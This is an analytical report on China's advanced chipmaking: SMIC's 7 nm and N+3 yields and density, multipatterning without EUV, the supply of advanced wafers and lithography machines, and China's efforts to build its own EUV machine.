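Much of the learning happens before mass production. TSMC's 2 nm process reportedly yielded more than 60% in trial production, about a year before mass production was due (TrendForce, *TSMC’s 2nm Trial Yield Reportedly Exceeds 60%*, December 2024). The process also reportedly had fewer defects than its predecessors at the same stage, even though it used a new type of transistor (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*, April 2025).

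The N7 result is the most relevant to China because TSMC achieved it without EUV. Patel and colleagues point out that TSMC used an early version of the ASML immersion machines that SMIC also has. The lack of EUV therefore can't by itself explain low yields at 7 nm. Good tools don't guarantee high yields either. For example, Samsung had poor yields on the 4 nm-class process it used for a Qualcomm phone chip in 2022.

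### The evidence on Chinese yields

No public yield figure for a Chinese processor die comes from direct measurement. Teardowns can't measure yield, because every chip on sale has already passed its tests and the discarded dies aren't available to count. TechInsights established in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) that SMIC had made Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip on N+3, its newest process. Ahmad and Wagner measured the same chip's features to within a few nanometres in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026).

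The available numbers are leaks, analysts' estimates and model results. According to Wccftech, the Financial Times got its Huawei figures from two people with knowledge of the matter. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) repeated those figures. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* doubted an earlier leak of a 20% yield for the Ascend 910B, because the chip would be uneconomic to produce at that yield. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* took Morgan Stanley's forecast from a snippet on social media. Wccftech also quoted a similar estimate from a Mizuho analyst.

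Two figures for SMIC's 5 nm-class process deserve the least weight. One comes from a Korean press report that a forum user reposted in SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*. The other is a tipster's claim that, according to Wccftech, a second leaker said was made up.

| Date | Product | Yield | Origin | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | SMIC 7 nm | 0.14 flaws per cm² | Patel and colleagues | Hearsay from China |
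| Late 2023 | SMIC 7 nm, at launch | Under 40% | TD Cowen, in LaPedus | Analyst's estimate, given in 2025 |
| Early 2024 | Huawei AI chips | 20% | Financial Times, in TrendForce | Leak, published in 2025 |
| Mid-2024 | Ascend 910B | 20% | Press report, in Tom's Hardware | Leak |
| February 2025 | Ascend 910C | Nearly 40% | Financial Times, in TrendForce | Leak |
| 2025 | Ascend 910 series | About 30% | Mizuho, in Wccftech | Analyst's estimate |
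| End of 2025 | SMIC AI chips | 30% | Morgan Stanley, in Wccftech | Forecast |
| June 2025 | SMIC 7 nm | 60–70% | TD Cowen, in LaPedus | Analyst's estimate |
| June 2025 | Three Huawei chips, 7 nm class | 25–46% | Sam Wang, in LaPedus | Model |
| June 2025 | The same chips, 5 nm class | 15–36% | Sam Wang, in LaPedus | Model |
| June 2025 | SMIC "5.5 nm" pilot line | Under 20% | TD Cowen, in LaPedus | Analyst's estimate |
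| 2025 | SMIC 5 nm | About 30% | Korean press, in SemiWiki | Forecast |
| 2025 | SMIC 5 nm | 60–70% | Tipster, in Wccftech | Disputed rumour |
| Late 2025 | Cambricon's largest dies | About 20% | Bloomberg, in Tom's Hardware | Press report |

Die size explains part of the conflict between the estimates. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, argued in December 2024 that a yield percentage means little unless the die size is known. TD Cowen gave its 60–70% estimate while discussing Huawei's phones. If it refers to chips the size of the Kirin 9020, it implies a defect density of 0.26 to 0.37. A 40% yield on the 910C's much larger die implies a defect density of only 0.14. The lower yield would mean a lower defect density, so die size alone can't explain the gap between the two estimates.

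The yield estimates may differ because they count different things. If the Financial Times' sources included dies with a core switched off, a process with 0.26 flaws per square centimetre could yield about 39% on the 910C's die, as in the earlier example. Another possible explanation is that some of the dies came from TSMC. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* attributes the chip to SMIC's 7 nm process, but SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. Including those dies in the count would overstate SMIC's yield.

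The two estimates for 2023 are even further apart. At 0.14 flaws per square centimetre, 83% of chips the size of the Kirin 9020 would be flawless, whereas TD Cowen put SMIC's yield at launch below 40%. Both could be right if fewer than half of the flawless chips met their speed and power targets.

Patel and colleagues thought the parametric yield was probably better than that. A chipmaker with poor parametric yield often loosens its standards and sells chips that vary a lot, but Chinese forum users had found little variation between Huawei's phones. This is weak evidence. The 20% yield reported for Huawei's AI chips a few months later suggests about 0.24 flaws per square centimetre if those chips used the 665 mm² die, so the 0.14 figure was probably too optimistic.

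Wang modelled yields for a phone chip and two AI accelerators. By the simple formula, a process that yields 46% on a 137 mm² die would yield 2% on a 665 mm² die. Wang's lowest modelled yield at 7 nm is 25%, so Wang probably allowed for clustered flaws or spare cores, or assumed smaller dies.

The Cambricon figure sets a lower limit on defect density. A lithography machine can't print a die much larger than 850 mm², and a 20% yield at that size implies 0.19 flaws per square centimetre, or more if the die is smaller. Together with TD Cowen's estimate, this suggests that SMIC's 7 nm process had an effective defect density of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per square centimetre in 2025, counting speed and power failures as flaws. That is two to four times the density of TSMC's N7 three quarters into volume production, although SMIC had been selling 7 nm phone chips for about two years.

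### How long SMIC has needed

What counts as a usable yield depends on who is paying, because a government that wants AI chips badly enough can pay for lower yields. The Financial Times reported that Huawei's Ascend line became profitable for the first time at a yield of nearly 40%, and that Huawei was aiming for 60%, the norm for similar chips. SMIC also has other uses for its wafers. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, one wafer gives about 320 working phone chips or enough dies for seven Ascend 910Cs. SemiAnalysis says this is why SMIC had given AI chips a fairly small share of its capacity by September 2025.

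By the Financial Times' account, SMIC's 7 nm process took about a year and a half to go from its first phones in late 2023 to profitable AI chips in February 2025. In September 2023, Patel and colleagues predicted that SMIC would probably be able to make large AI dies within two years. SMIC did make them in that time, but two years after the prediction SemiAnalysis, the firm Patel and colleagues wrote for, still described SMIC's yields as poor. SemiAnalysis blamed the immature process, export controls and the difficulty of making large dies.

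With free access to tools, the new fab in the worked timeline packages its first chips in month 27. If it were also learning a new process at SMIC's pace, adding that year and a half means large AI dies would reach a yield of 40% in roughly month 45. A chipmaker can avoid much of this delay by developing the process in an older fab and then copying it in the new one. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its two newest processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, on government orders. Hua Hong's engineers will still have to find the faults in their own machines, but they can start from recipes that work.

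SMIC is now trying to make the same progression with N+3, which Huawei first used in phones in late 2025. If it takes the same year and a half, SMIC would be making large AI dies profitably by around mid-2027. It could take longer because N+3 needs more multipatterning than SMIC's earlier processes. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) judged that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre chips because yields on such large dies would be too low.

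Epoch AI says that Huawei nonetheless had the first version of the Ascend 950, whose dies SMIC makes on N+3, in mass production by the first quarter of 2026. This is more realistic than making the 910C on N+3 because the Ascend 950's dies are smaller, and smaller dies can reach the same yield with more flaws per square centimetre. By the simple formula, a 400 mm² die yields 40% at 0.23 flaws per square centimetre, while the 910C's die needs 0.14 to reach that yield. If N+3's flaw density falls at the same rate as its predecessor's, the Ascend 950 should reach a profitable yield sooner than the 910C would have on the same process.

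## How far can a chipmaker go without EUV machines?

Without EUV machines, a chipmaker can probably reach the transistor density of TSMC's 5 nm process, which entered production in 2020. SMIC has not reached that density yet, as its N+3 process falls about 18% short. Immersion DUV machines could print still finer lines by using more passes, but each extra pass makes a wafer slower and more expensive to produce.

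### What a single exposure can print

Engineers describe how fine a pattern is by its pitch, the distance from one edge of a line to the same edge of the next. Half of that, the half-pitch, is roughly the width of one line. A short formula gives the smallest half-pitch that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine focuses on the wafer. It can't exceed 1 in air, but the water in immersion machines raises it to 1.35. The factor k1 depends on the mask, the lighting and the photoresist. Engineers can lower k1 by improving all three, but the laws of optics keep it from going below 0.25 for repeating lines.

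| | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 193 nm | 13.5 nm |
| Numerical aperture | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| Smallest half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 | 35.7 nm | 10.2 nm |
| Half-pitch that ASML specifies | 38 nm | 13 nm |
| Smallest practical pitch | 76 nm | 26 nm |

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than the deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light used in immersion machines, but standard EUV machines print lines only about three times finer because they focus a much narrower cone of light.

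The finest wires in N+3 have a pitch of 32.5 nm. An EUV machine could print them in one exposure, but SMIC has to make them in several passes with an immersion machine.

### How multipatterning works

The simplest method is to print every second line, etch those lines into the wafer, coat it with fresh photoresist, and then print and etch the lines in between. This halves the pitch, from 76 nm to 38 nm at best. A fab can also add more rounds of printing and etching. According to SemiWiki, Chinese groups considered using six masks for a single layer of a 5 nm chip in work they presented in 2023.

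This method depends on overlay, the accuracy with which a machine places one pattern on top of another. Suppose the lines and gaps are both 20 nm wide. If the second set of lines lands 1.5 nm too far right, the gap on one side of each line grows to 21.5 nm and the other shrinks to 18.5 nm. Larger errors can make neighbouring wires touch. According to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, ASML can't sell China machines with an overlay error below 1.5 nm, although its best machines achieve less than 1 nm.

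For the most tightly packed lines, fabs let a thin film set the position of the new lines, so they don't need a second exposure to line up with the first. Ahmad and Wagner worked out how SMIC probably makes the fins in N+3, the thin ridges of silicon that form its transistors:

1. The lithography machine prints temporary lines at a pitch of 128 nm, which is easy to do in one exposure.
2. The fab coats the lines with an even film, then etches the film off all the flat surfaces. Film remains only on the two sides of each line.
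3. The fab removes the temporary lines. Two narrow strips of film now stand where each line was, at a pitch of 64 nm.
4. The fab uses these strips as new temporary lines and repeats the process. Each original line has now produced four strips, at a pitch of 32 nm.
5. Further exposures mark the pieces to cut away, because a circuit needs separate segments and not endless stripes.

This process is called quadruple patterning, or double patterning if step 4 is skipped. The cuts still have to be in the right places, and small errors in the film's thickness become errors in the width of the lines. N+3's finest wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm wide, which Ahmad and Wagner see as a sign of quadruple patterning.

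In theory, an immersion machine could use quadruple patterning to make features at a pitch of 19 nm, finer than a single EUV exposure can print. Cost and yield therefore limit a fab without EUV before resolution does.

Every pass repeats the coating, exposure, development, etching and cleaning, so a fab also needs more machines for these jobs. Before any company had begun 7 nm production, Semiconductor Engineering reported that ASML counted 34 lithography steps with immersion machines and nine with EUV alone. ASML wanted to sell EUV machines, so its comparison may favor them slightly. The 25 extra steps add flaws, and if each step and its etching take a day, they also keep a wafer in the fab for more than three weeks longer.

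### From SMIC's first 7 nm chip to N+3

By 2022, SMIC was shipping 7 nm-class chips made on a process called N+1, about four years after TSMC first shipped chips of that class. In late 2023, Huawei released a phone with the Kirin 9000s, which SMIC made on an improved process, N+2. TSMC had made that chip's predecessor at 5 nm, so Huawei had to accept a coarser process to return to its own phone chips.

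SMIC's yields on such chips have been poor, but the many people who doubted it could make them in quantity were probably too pessimistic. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in January 2024 that SMIC would not reach a commercially meaningful volume if it tried to advance without EUV. "The yield is going to kill you," he said, as quoted by Fortune (2024). But SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough processor dies in 2025 for a million Ascend 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910B.

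Huawei used N+2 for two more phone chips and moved to N+3 with the Kirin 9030 in late 2025. Ahmad and Wagner used an electron microscope to compare slices of the Kirin 9030 with slices of a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a refined 7 nm process that uses EUV. The N+2 figures below are calculated from the percentages they give.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between transistor gates | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
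| Height of a standard circuit block | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the finest wires | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | About 40 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | – | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The first two rows together determine how much area a circuit takes up. The same circuit needs about 18% less area on N+3 than on N+2. SMIC gained some of the extra density through the layout of the transistors. For example, N+3 places the electrical contact for each gate directly above the transistor, whereas N6 puts it to one side, which takes more room.

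SMIC has slightly exceeded the density of TSMC's N6 process without using EUV, but it needed quadruple patterning for its finest wires, where N6 needs only double patterning.

### Is N+3 a 5 nm process?

Whether N+3 is labelled a 7 nm or a 5 nm process affects how far behind SMIC appears to be. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* calls it an enhanced 7 nm process intended to perform like a 5 nm one. TechInsights objects to treating it as a true 5 nm process. Its analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, quoted by 3DTested, wrote that N+3 "remains substantially less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

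The measured density supports TechInsights' assessment. N+3 has 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 138 million for TSMC's 5 nm process and 224 million for N3P, which TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips.

N+3 is 38% less dense overall than the densest version of 18A, Intel's newest process. Comparing only the finest wires can give a very different impression, because N+3's are closer together than those in the 18A chips Intel now sells, which have a pitch of 36 nm. But the finest wires are only the short ones inside each circuit block.

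N+3 hasn't given Huawei the efficiency of a recent process either. The Kirin 9030's fastest core uses 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on one watt. Apple also has better core designs, so the process explains only part of this difference.

TechInsights expects N+3's yields to be too low for data-centre AI chips, but thinks China might keep developing the process for national pride even if it fails commercially. Epoch AI and Nikkei Asia report that Huawei nonetheless uses N+3 for its latest Ascend chips, with smaller dies to limit the yield problem. TechInsights may still be right about the economics, but a buyer that can't import better chips will pay more for each working chip.

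### What could follow N+3

SMIC had published no roadmap for its advanced processes when the Kirin 9030 came out, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. Ahmad and Wagner used the dimensions of SMIC's N+3 process to estimate what the next two, N+4 and N+5, could achieve.

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Similar to |
|---|---|---|
| N+3 | 113 | TSMC N6 |
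| N+4 (estimate) | 138 | TSMC's 5 nm process |
| N+5 (estimate) | 164 | The faster, less dense version of Intel 18A |

For N+4, SMIC would have to fit each circuit block into a height of 198 nm and space the gates 54 nm apart. Each block would have room for fewer wires, and one or two more wiring layers would probably need quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner think each change is plausible but expect the combination to take longer than the two-year move from N+2 to N+3, which would put N+4 after late 2027. Epoch AI similarly expects Huawei to use N+4 in the Ascend 970, due in late 2028.

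N+5 would need a bigger change. SMIC could move the power wires to the back of the wafer, which would free space on the front for signals. Its engineers would have to thin the wafer and connect to the transistors from behind with great precision. The resulting chips might be as dense as some of Intel's newest, but they would cost much more to make.

If N+4 chips first go on sale in 2028, SMIC will have reached TSMC's 5 nm density eight years after TSMC did, up from a four-year lag for its first 7 nm chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's leading process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030. A Chinese designer would need roughly twice as much silicon for the same number of transistors, and so more wafers.

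### How many advanced wafers China can make

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would have the capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of the year, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called these figures conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) summarises a much lower figure that two of Nikkei Asia's sources gave in February 2026. They said that China was making fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers, presumably per month, and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. One also mentioned a goal of another 500,000 by 2030.

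The gap between the estimates is wider than it looks, because SemiAnalysis counted only SMIC, while Nikkei Asia's sources were describing the whole country. This may be because SemiAnalysis estimated capacity and the sources described output. If so, SMIC is unlikely to have left half of its advanced lines idle for lack of orders. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's 7nm capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. More likely, some machines were in place but not yet ready for production.

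A rough check against known products suggests that the lower estimate of SMIC's output, 20,000 wafers a month, could cover both Huawei's Ascend AI chips and a large phone business. SemiAnalysis's forecast for SMIC's Ascend production in 2025 comes to about 2.5 million dies, with two for each 910C and one for each 910B. With 80 dies on a wafer and a 30% yield, SMIC would need about 8,700 wafers a month to make them. The remaining 11,300 would be enough for more than 40 million Huawei phone chips a year.

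SMIC's accounts give another check, though a weaker one. 凤凰网's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's third quarter, gives these figures:

| SMIC, third quarter of 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.19 billion, up 34% in a year |
| Share of capacity in use | 97.3% |
| Monthly capacity, in 8-inch wafers | 1.117 million |
| Share of wafer revenue from phones, computers and wearables | 40% |
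| Share from consumer electronics, industry and cars | 60% |

A 12-inch wafer, the size used for advanced chips, has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so SMIC's total capacity is equivalent to about 496,000 12-inch wafers a month. Of that total, 20,000 wafers would be 4% and 45,000 would be 9%.

SMIC doesn't report its advanced processes separately, but they should account for a larger share of its revenue than of its wafers. Assuming a round price of $10,000 per advanced wafer, output of 45,000 a month would have earned about 44% of SMIC's wafer revenue, more than it received from phones, computers and wearables combined. At 20,000 a month the share would be about 20%, which fits the accounts better. This isn't conclusive, because the real price may be lower and SMIC may count AI chips under another heading. Nikkei Asia's lower figure is probably closer to China's actual output in early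 2026.

SMIC's revenue growth is a poor measure of its AI processor output. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports that the company's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credited faster demand for "AI-related" chips, such as power-management, speciality memory and controller chips. Most of these don't need a 7 nm process. Zhao also said the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028, with computing chips possibly staying scarce after that.

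Other companies are adding advanced lines. Hua Hong, which used to make only older kinds of chips, has begun 7 nm production with help from Huawei. According to heise, which cites Reuters, Hua Hong is expected to make several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, and the AI chip designer Biren is a customer. Nikkei Asia reports that a Huawei-backed company in Dongguan, founded in late 2023, also aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. Huawei's own network of fabs looks unlikely to overtake SMIC's output in 2026, though SemiAnalysis cites reports that it could. Hua Hong is starting slowly, and customers are still competing for SMIC's lines.

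China's government helps decide who gets the wafers. According to Nikkei Asia's sources, Huawei has the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and smaller designers. This may explain why some designers can't get enough processor wafers while Huawei lacks memory for the dies it already has.

### How many lithography machines the wafers need

Each advanced wafer occupies immersion machines many times, so a fab's lithography capacity depends on the number of passes:

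machines needed = wafers per month × immersion passes per wafer / exposures per machine per month

ASML's newer immersion machines can expose up to 295 wafers an hour, or about 212,000 in a 30-day month. Maintenance, test wafers and waiting reduce that. The table is based on an assumed rate of 60% of the maximum, or about 127,000 exposures a month per machine.

ASML's early count of 34 steps is a reasonable low estimate for the number of passes. The table's high estimate is 60, based on Patel and colleagues, who reported more than 60 lithography layers in total for SMIC's 7 nm process. This is probably too high, because older machines can print the coarser layers.

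| Advanced wafers per month | Machines at 34 passes | Machines at 60 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (Nikkei Asia, early 2026) | 5 | 9 |
| 45,000 (SemiAnalysis, end of 2025) | 12 | 21 |
| 100,000 (target for 2027–2028) | 27 | 47 |
| 600,000 (target for 2030) | 160 | 280 |

China has many more DUV machines than its current advanced output requires. AI Futures Project says China imported about 180 between 2021 and 2024. These are probably the immersion models, because China's imports of all lithography machines were far higher. CRI's *Research Report on China's Lithography Machine Import 2023-2032* counts 406 in 2021 alone, at an average of $2.8 million each, whereas a new immersion machine costs tens of millions.

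Many of the 180 machines arrived just before restrictions took effect. TechNode (2023) reported that the value of China's chipmaking equipment imports from the Netherlands rose tenfold in November 2023, weeks before ASML's licences for its better immersion machines expired. ASML's customers were waiting about 18 months for delivery, so Chinese fabs probably ordered these machines in mid-2022, before the American controls that October.

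The target of 100,000 wafers a month would take between 15% and 26% of those 180 machines. AI Futures Project argues that China can't expand its most advanced production without further imports or good machines of its own. Judging by these figures, it could still expand, at least to 100,000 wafers a month, by moving machines from other work. Even the older NXT:1980 series, which China can still buy, can produce 7 nm chips, according to SemiAnalysis. But memory makers and fabs for older chips use the same machines and would have to give up some output. The 2030 target is much less realistic, since it would take nearly all of the 180 machines at the lower pass count and far more than 180 at the higher one.

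The number of machines needed is likely to be above the low estimates. On one of ASML's recent models, the overlay error is 0.9 nm if the same machine prints both patterns and 1.3 nm if two different machines print them. Fabs therefore have a reason to send a wafer back to the same machine for its finest layers, even if another is free. Later processes will also use more passes. If N+4 needed 45 passes instead of 34, producing 100,000 wafers a month would require 35 machines instead of 27.

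Chinese fabs can get somewhat more out of their machines by upgrading them. Tom's Hardware points out that upgrades are hard to prevent because repairs use the same kinds of parts.

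## Why is an EUV machine so hard to copy, and how far has China got?

EUV machines would spare Chinese fabs most of the extra passes that multipatterning requires. China can't buy the machines, so it is trying to build its own. A team in Shenzhen has a prototype that generates EUV light, though nobody has reported a working chip from it.

An EUV machine is hard to copy partly because a weakness in one part makes the others harder to build. If the mirrors reflect slightly too little light, the light source has to be much stronger, and a stronger source does more damage to the mirrors.

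### How the machine makes and steers its light

According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, neither lamps nor lasers can produce 13.5 nm light directly. The company's engineers make it from exploding droplets of tin:

1. A generator shoots tiny droplets of molten tin through a vacuum chamber.
2. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, which gives the next pulse a better target.
3. A much stronger pulse heats the tin to about 200,000 °C. The tin becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and gives off EUV light.
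4. A curved mirror, the collector, focuses this light through a small opening into the main part of the machine.
5. More mirrors shape the light and direct it onto the mask. The mask reflects the pattern towards a last set of mirrors, which shrink it and focus it on the wafer.

The table gives the main requirements and suppliers. Besides ASML, the sources are Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*, heise online's *EUV Lithography* and Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*

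| Part | What production requires | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Drive laser | More than 20 kW for a 200 W light source; up to 40 kW in current machines | Trumpf, Germany |
| Tin source | 50,000–60,000 droplets a second, each about 30 micrometres wide | Cymer, United States, part of ASML since 2013 |
| Mirrors | About 67% of the light reflected at each mirror | Zeiss, Germany |
| Mask stage | More than four exposures a second | ASML's own team in Connecticut |
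| Wafer stage | Position correct to within a nanometre, with 20,000 adjustments a second | VDL, Netherlands |
| Controls | Light dose correct to within 0.5%; more than 100,000 sensors and actuators | ASML |

Fomenkov and colleagues, who worked on the source at ASML and Cymer, wrote in 2017 that about 5% of the laser's energy turned into EUV light. At that rate, a 20,000 W laser produces about 1,000 W of EUV light at the plasma, and only about 200 W of that reaches the main machine. ASML's first sources for customers converted just 0.8%. Much of the improvement comes from flattening the droplets before the main laser pulse hits them. Trumpf told Kuo (2026), in *Trumpf builds EUV moat with 40 years of chip tech*, that its laser rested on more than 40 years of research.

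Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. A plain metal mirror would also absorb most of the light, so Zeiss coats its mirrors with more than 100 thin layers, mainly of molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the reflections reinforce one another only at wavelengths near 13.5 nm.

Fomenkov and colleagues count ten reflections between the source and the wafer. Each mirror reflects 67% of the light, so about 2% (0.67¹⁰) reaches the wafer. If a Chinese supplier's mirrors reflected 60%, that share would fall to 0.6% (0.60¹⁰), and the machine would need a light source three times as strong to print wafers at the same speed.

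The mirrors' shape also has to be nearly perfect. A bump 1 nm high shortens the light's path by 2 nm, because the light travels to the mirror and back. That is 15% of EUV light's wavelength, enough to distort the image. The same bump on a glass lens in an immersion machine would shift the light by only about 0.3% of its wavelength.

heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* compares an EUV mirror to an Earth on which the largest bump is a toy car. For a mirror half a metre wide, that works out at roughly a nanometre. Errors from several mirrors add up, so most of the surface has to be much smoother than that. Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that the optics for ASML's newest kind of EUV machine have around 65,000 parts and take a year to produce.

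The mask is also a mirror, with a light-absorbing pattern on top. A tiny bump beneath the pattern can spoil the image in every exposure. The stages that carry the mask and wafer have to move in step as the light scans across them. One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 mm, so a wafer needs about 70 exposures. A machine that prints 220 wafers an hour makes more than four exposures a second and has to start, stop and realign both stages for each one.

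The control system times each laser pulse to hit a moving droplet and corrects for pulses that are too strong or too weak. Engineers held back about 45% of the output of ASML's early sources to leave room for these corrections. An unstable source needs a larger reserve, so it has less usable power.

### How light-source power sets wafers per hour

Every wafer needs a certain amount of light, the dose, to expose its photoresist. Half the power means twice the exposure time.

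Fomenkov and colleagues assumed a target of 100 wafers an hour, with the light on 60% of the time. Each wafer then takes 36 seconds, with 21.6 seconds for exposure and 14.4 for movement and other delays. Their figures imply a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre over about 600 cm², or about 12 joules per wafer. Delivering that in 21.6 seconds takes about 0.56 W at the wafer. They estimated that the source must supply 200 W, because the mirrors absorb light and the mask and other parts of the machine lose more.

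For a source of P watts, this gives:

seconds per wafer = 21.6 × 200 / P + 14.4

The last column below shows what ASML's machines have achieved or should achieve. The 2018 figure comes from ASML, and the others come from a Reuters report that Nenni reposted in *ASML unveils EUV light source advance that could yield 50% more chips*.

| Source power | Exposure time per wafer | Wafers per hour by the formula | ASML |
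|---|---|---|---|
| 15 W | 288 seconds | 12 | – |
| 100 W | 43 seconds | 63 | – |
| 250 W | 17 seconds | 114 | 125 in 2018 |
| 600 W | 7 seconds | 167 | 220 in early 2026 |
| 1,000 W | 4 seconds | 192 | 330 planned by 2030 |

Extra power raises output most when the source is weak. Above a few hundred watts, the machine spends most of its time moving, so ASML has had to speed up the stages too. ASML's product page for the TWINSCAN NXE:3800E, one of its recent machines, gives speeds at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, 50% more than the formula assumes. At 600 W, that dose takes about 11 seconds per wafer, which leaves less than six seconds for everything else, so a copy of the light source alone would not match ASML's output.

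The source also has to last, but tin from the explosions settles on the collector and dulls it. Engineers set an early lifetime target of 30,000 hours for the most critical parts. In *High-power LPP-EUV source for semiconductor HVM* (2022), the Japanese company Gigaphoton reported that a collector tested at about 125 W lost less than 0.15% of its reflectivity per billion pulses. At 50,000 pulses a second, a billion pulses take five and a half hours, so even that low rate could remove nearly a fifth of the reflectivity in a month. Gigaphoton had a 25 kW laser from Mitsubishi Electric and years of experience, yet ASML is still the only company that sells EUV lithography machines.

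### The Shenzhen prototype

Most of what outsiders know about China's prototype EUV machine comes from Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), which relies on anonymous sources with knowledge of the project. They said a team in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory finished the prototype in early 2025. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies, research institutes and thousands of engineers involved.

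The team includes former ASML engineers, some of whom work under false names. Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. Around 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and graduates who succeed get a bonus.

The builders salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. They also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. These parts can help move and position wafers, but the glass lenses from a DUV machine are useless for EUV light. A team can build one prototype from whatever it finds at auctions, but it needs suppliers that can make the same part repeatedly to build dozens of machines.

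ASML's most advanced EUV machines weigh 180 tonnes and are about the size of a school bus. After failing to match that size, the Shenzhen team made its prototype many times larger to get more power. It now fills nearly a whole factory floor. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

van Gerven (2025), in *China's EUV "breakthrough"?*, objected that a machine that emits EUV light is far from one that makes chips, and that "prototype" was a generous name for it. The objection is fair, because Reuters gave no figures for power, resolution or reliability. But the team had done more than switch on a light. One of Reuters' sources said that the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics had managed to bring the EUV light into the machine's optical system. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at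 ASML, told Reuters that real progress would mean a source with enough power, good reliability and little contamination. He had no doubt that China could eventually build one.

Earlier rumours were too optimistic. In March 2025, TrendForce relayed a claim that trial production would begin later that year and manufacturing in 2026. By December 2025, the prototype had not made a working chip. In September 2026, TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) repeated Reuters' account and did not report a working chip.

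The programme almost certainly exists. Asia Times noted that the Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, attacked the Reuters report without denying that the laboratory existed. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, chairman of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing its own EUV lithography.

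### Chinese mirrors

Reuters' sources said the prototype fell short largely because of its optics, as the team had struggled to get mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. The Changchun institute's work still needed considerable refinement. In March 2025 the institute was offering "uncapped" salaries to lithography researchers with doctorates.

China's DUV programme has a similar weakness. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that China's flagship DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses of a kind Zeiss sells only to ASML. This suggests that Chinese lenses aren't good enough, because the machine's builders would otherwise have little reason to depend on parts they can't reliably buy again, though they may have chosen the Zeiss lenses to save time. EUV mirrors are harder to make than DUV lenses.

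Patents give a rough idea of where Chinese engineers are making progress. TrendForce reports that the bank UBS found a surge in Chinese lithography patents, particularly for light sources and lasers. Chinese groups have also published power and efficiency figures for several light sources. Reports on the Shenzhen machine include no comparable figures for its mirrors, so the mirrors are probably further behind, though the figures could also be secret.

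Even good components may not work well together. A forum post in *Chinese semiconductor thread II* summarises a Chinese paper which says that China has made breakthroughs in light sources, moving stages and optics but still has to combine them into a complete machine. According to the paper, an ASML EUV machine has 100,000 components from 5,000 suppliers.

### The 15-watt light source

In October 2026, news outlets reported that the startup Langdao Silex had shown a prototype EUV light source at an industrial fair in Shanghai. The prototype works on the same principle as ASML's light source. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* traces the company, founded in 2024, to a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University.

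Langdao lists a 1,000 W laser, more than 15 W of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous operation. ASML's current EUV output is 600 W, about 40 times as high. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* points out that Langdao does not say where it measured the light, so the true difference may be larger.

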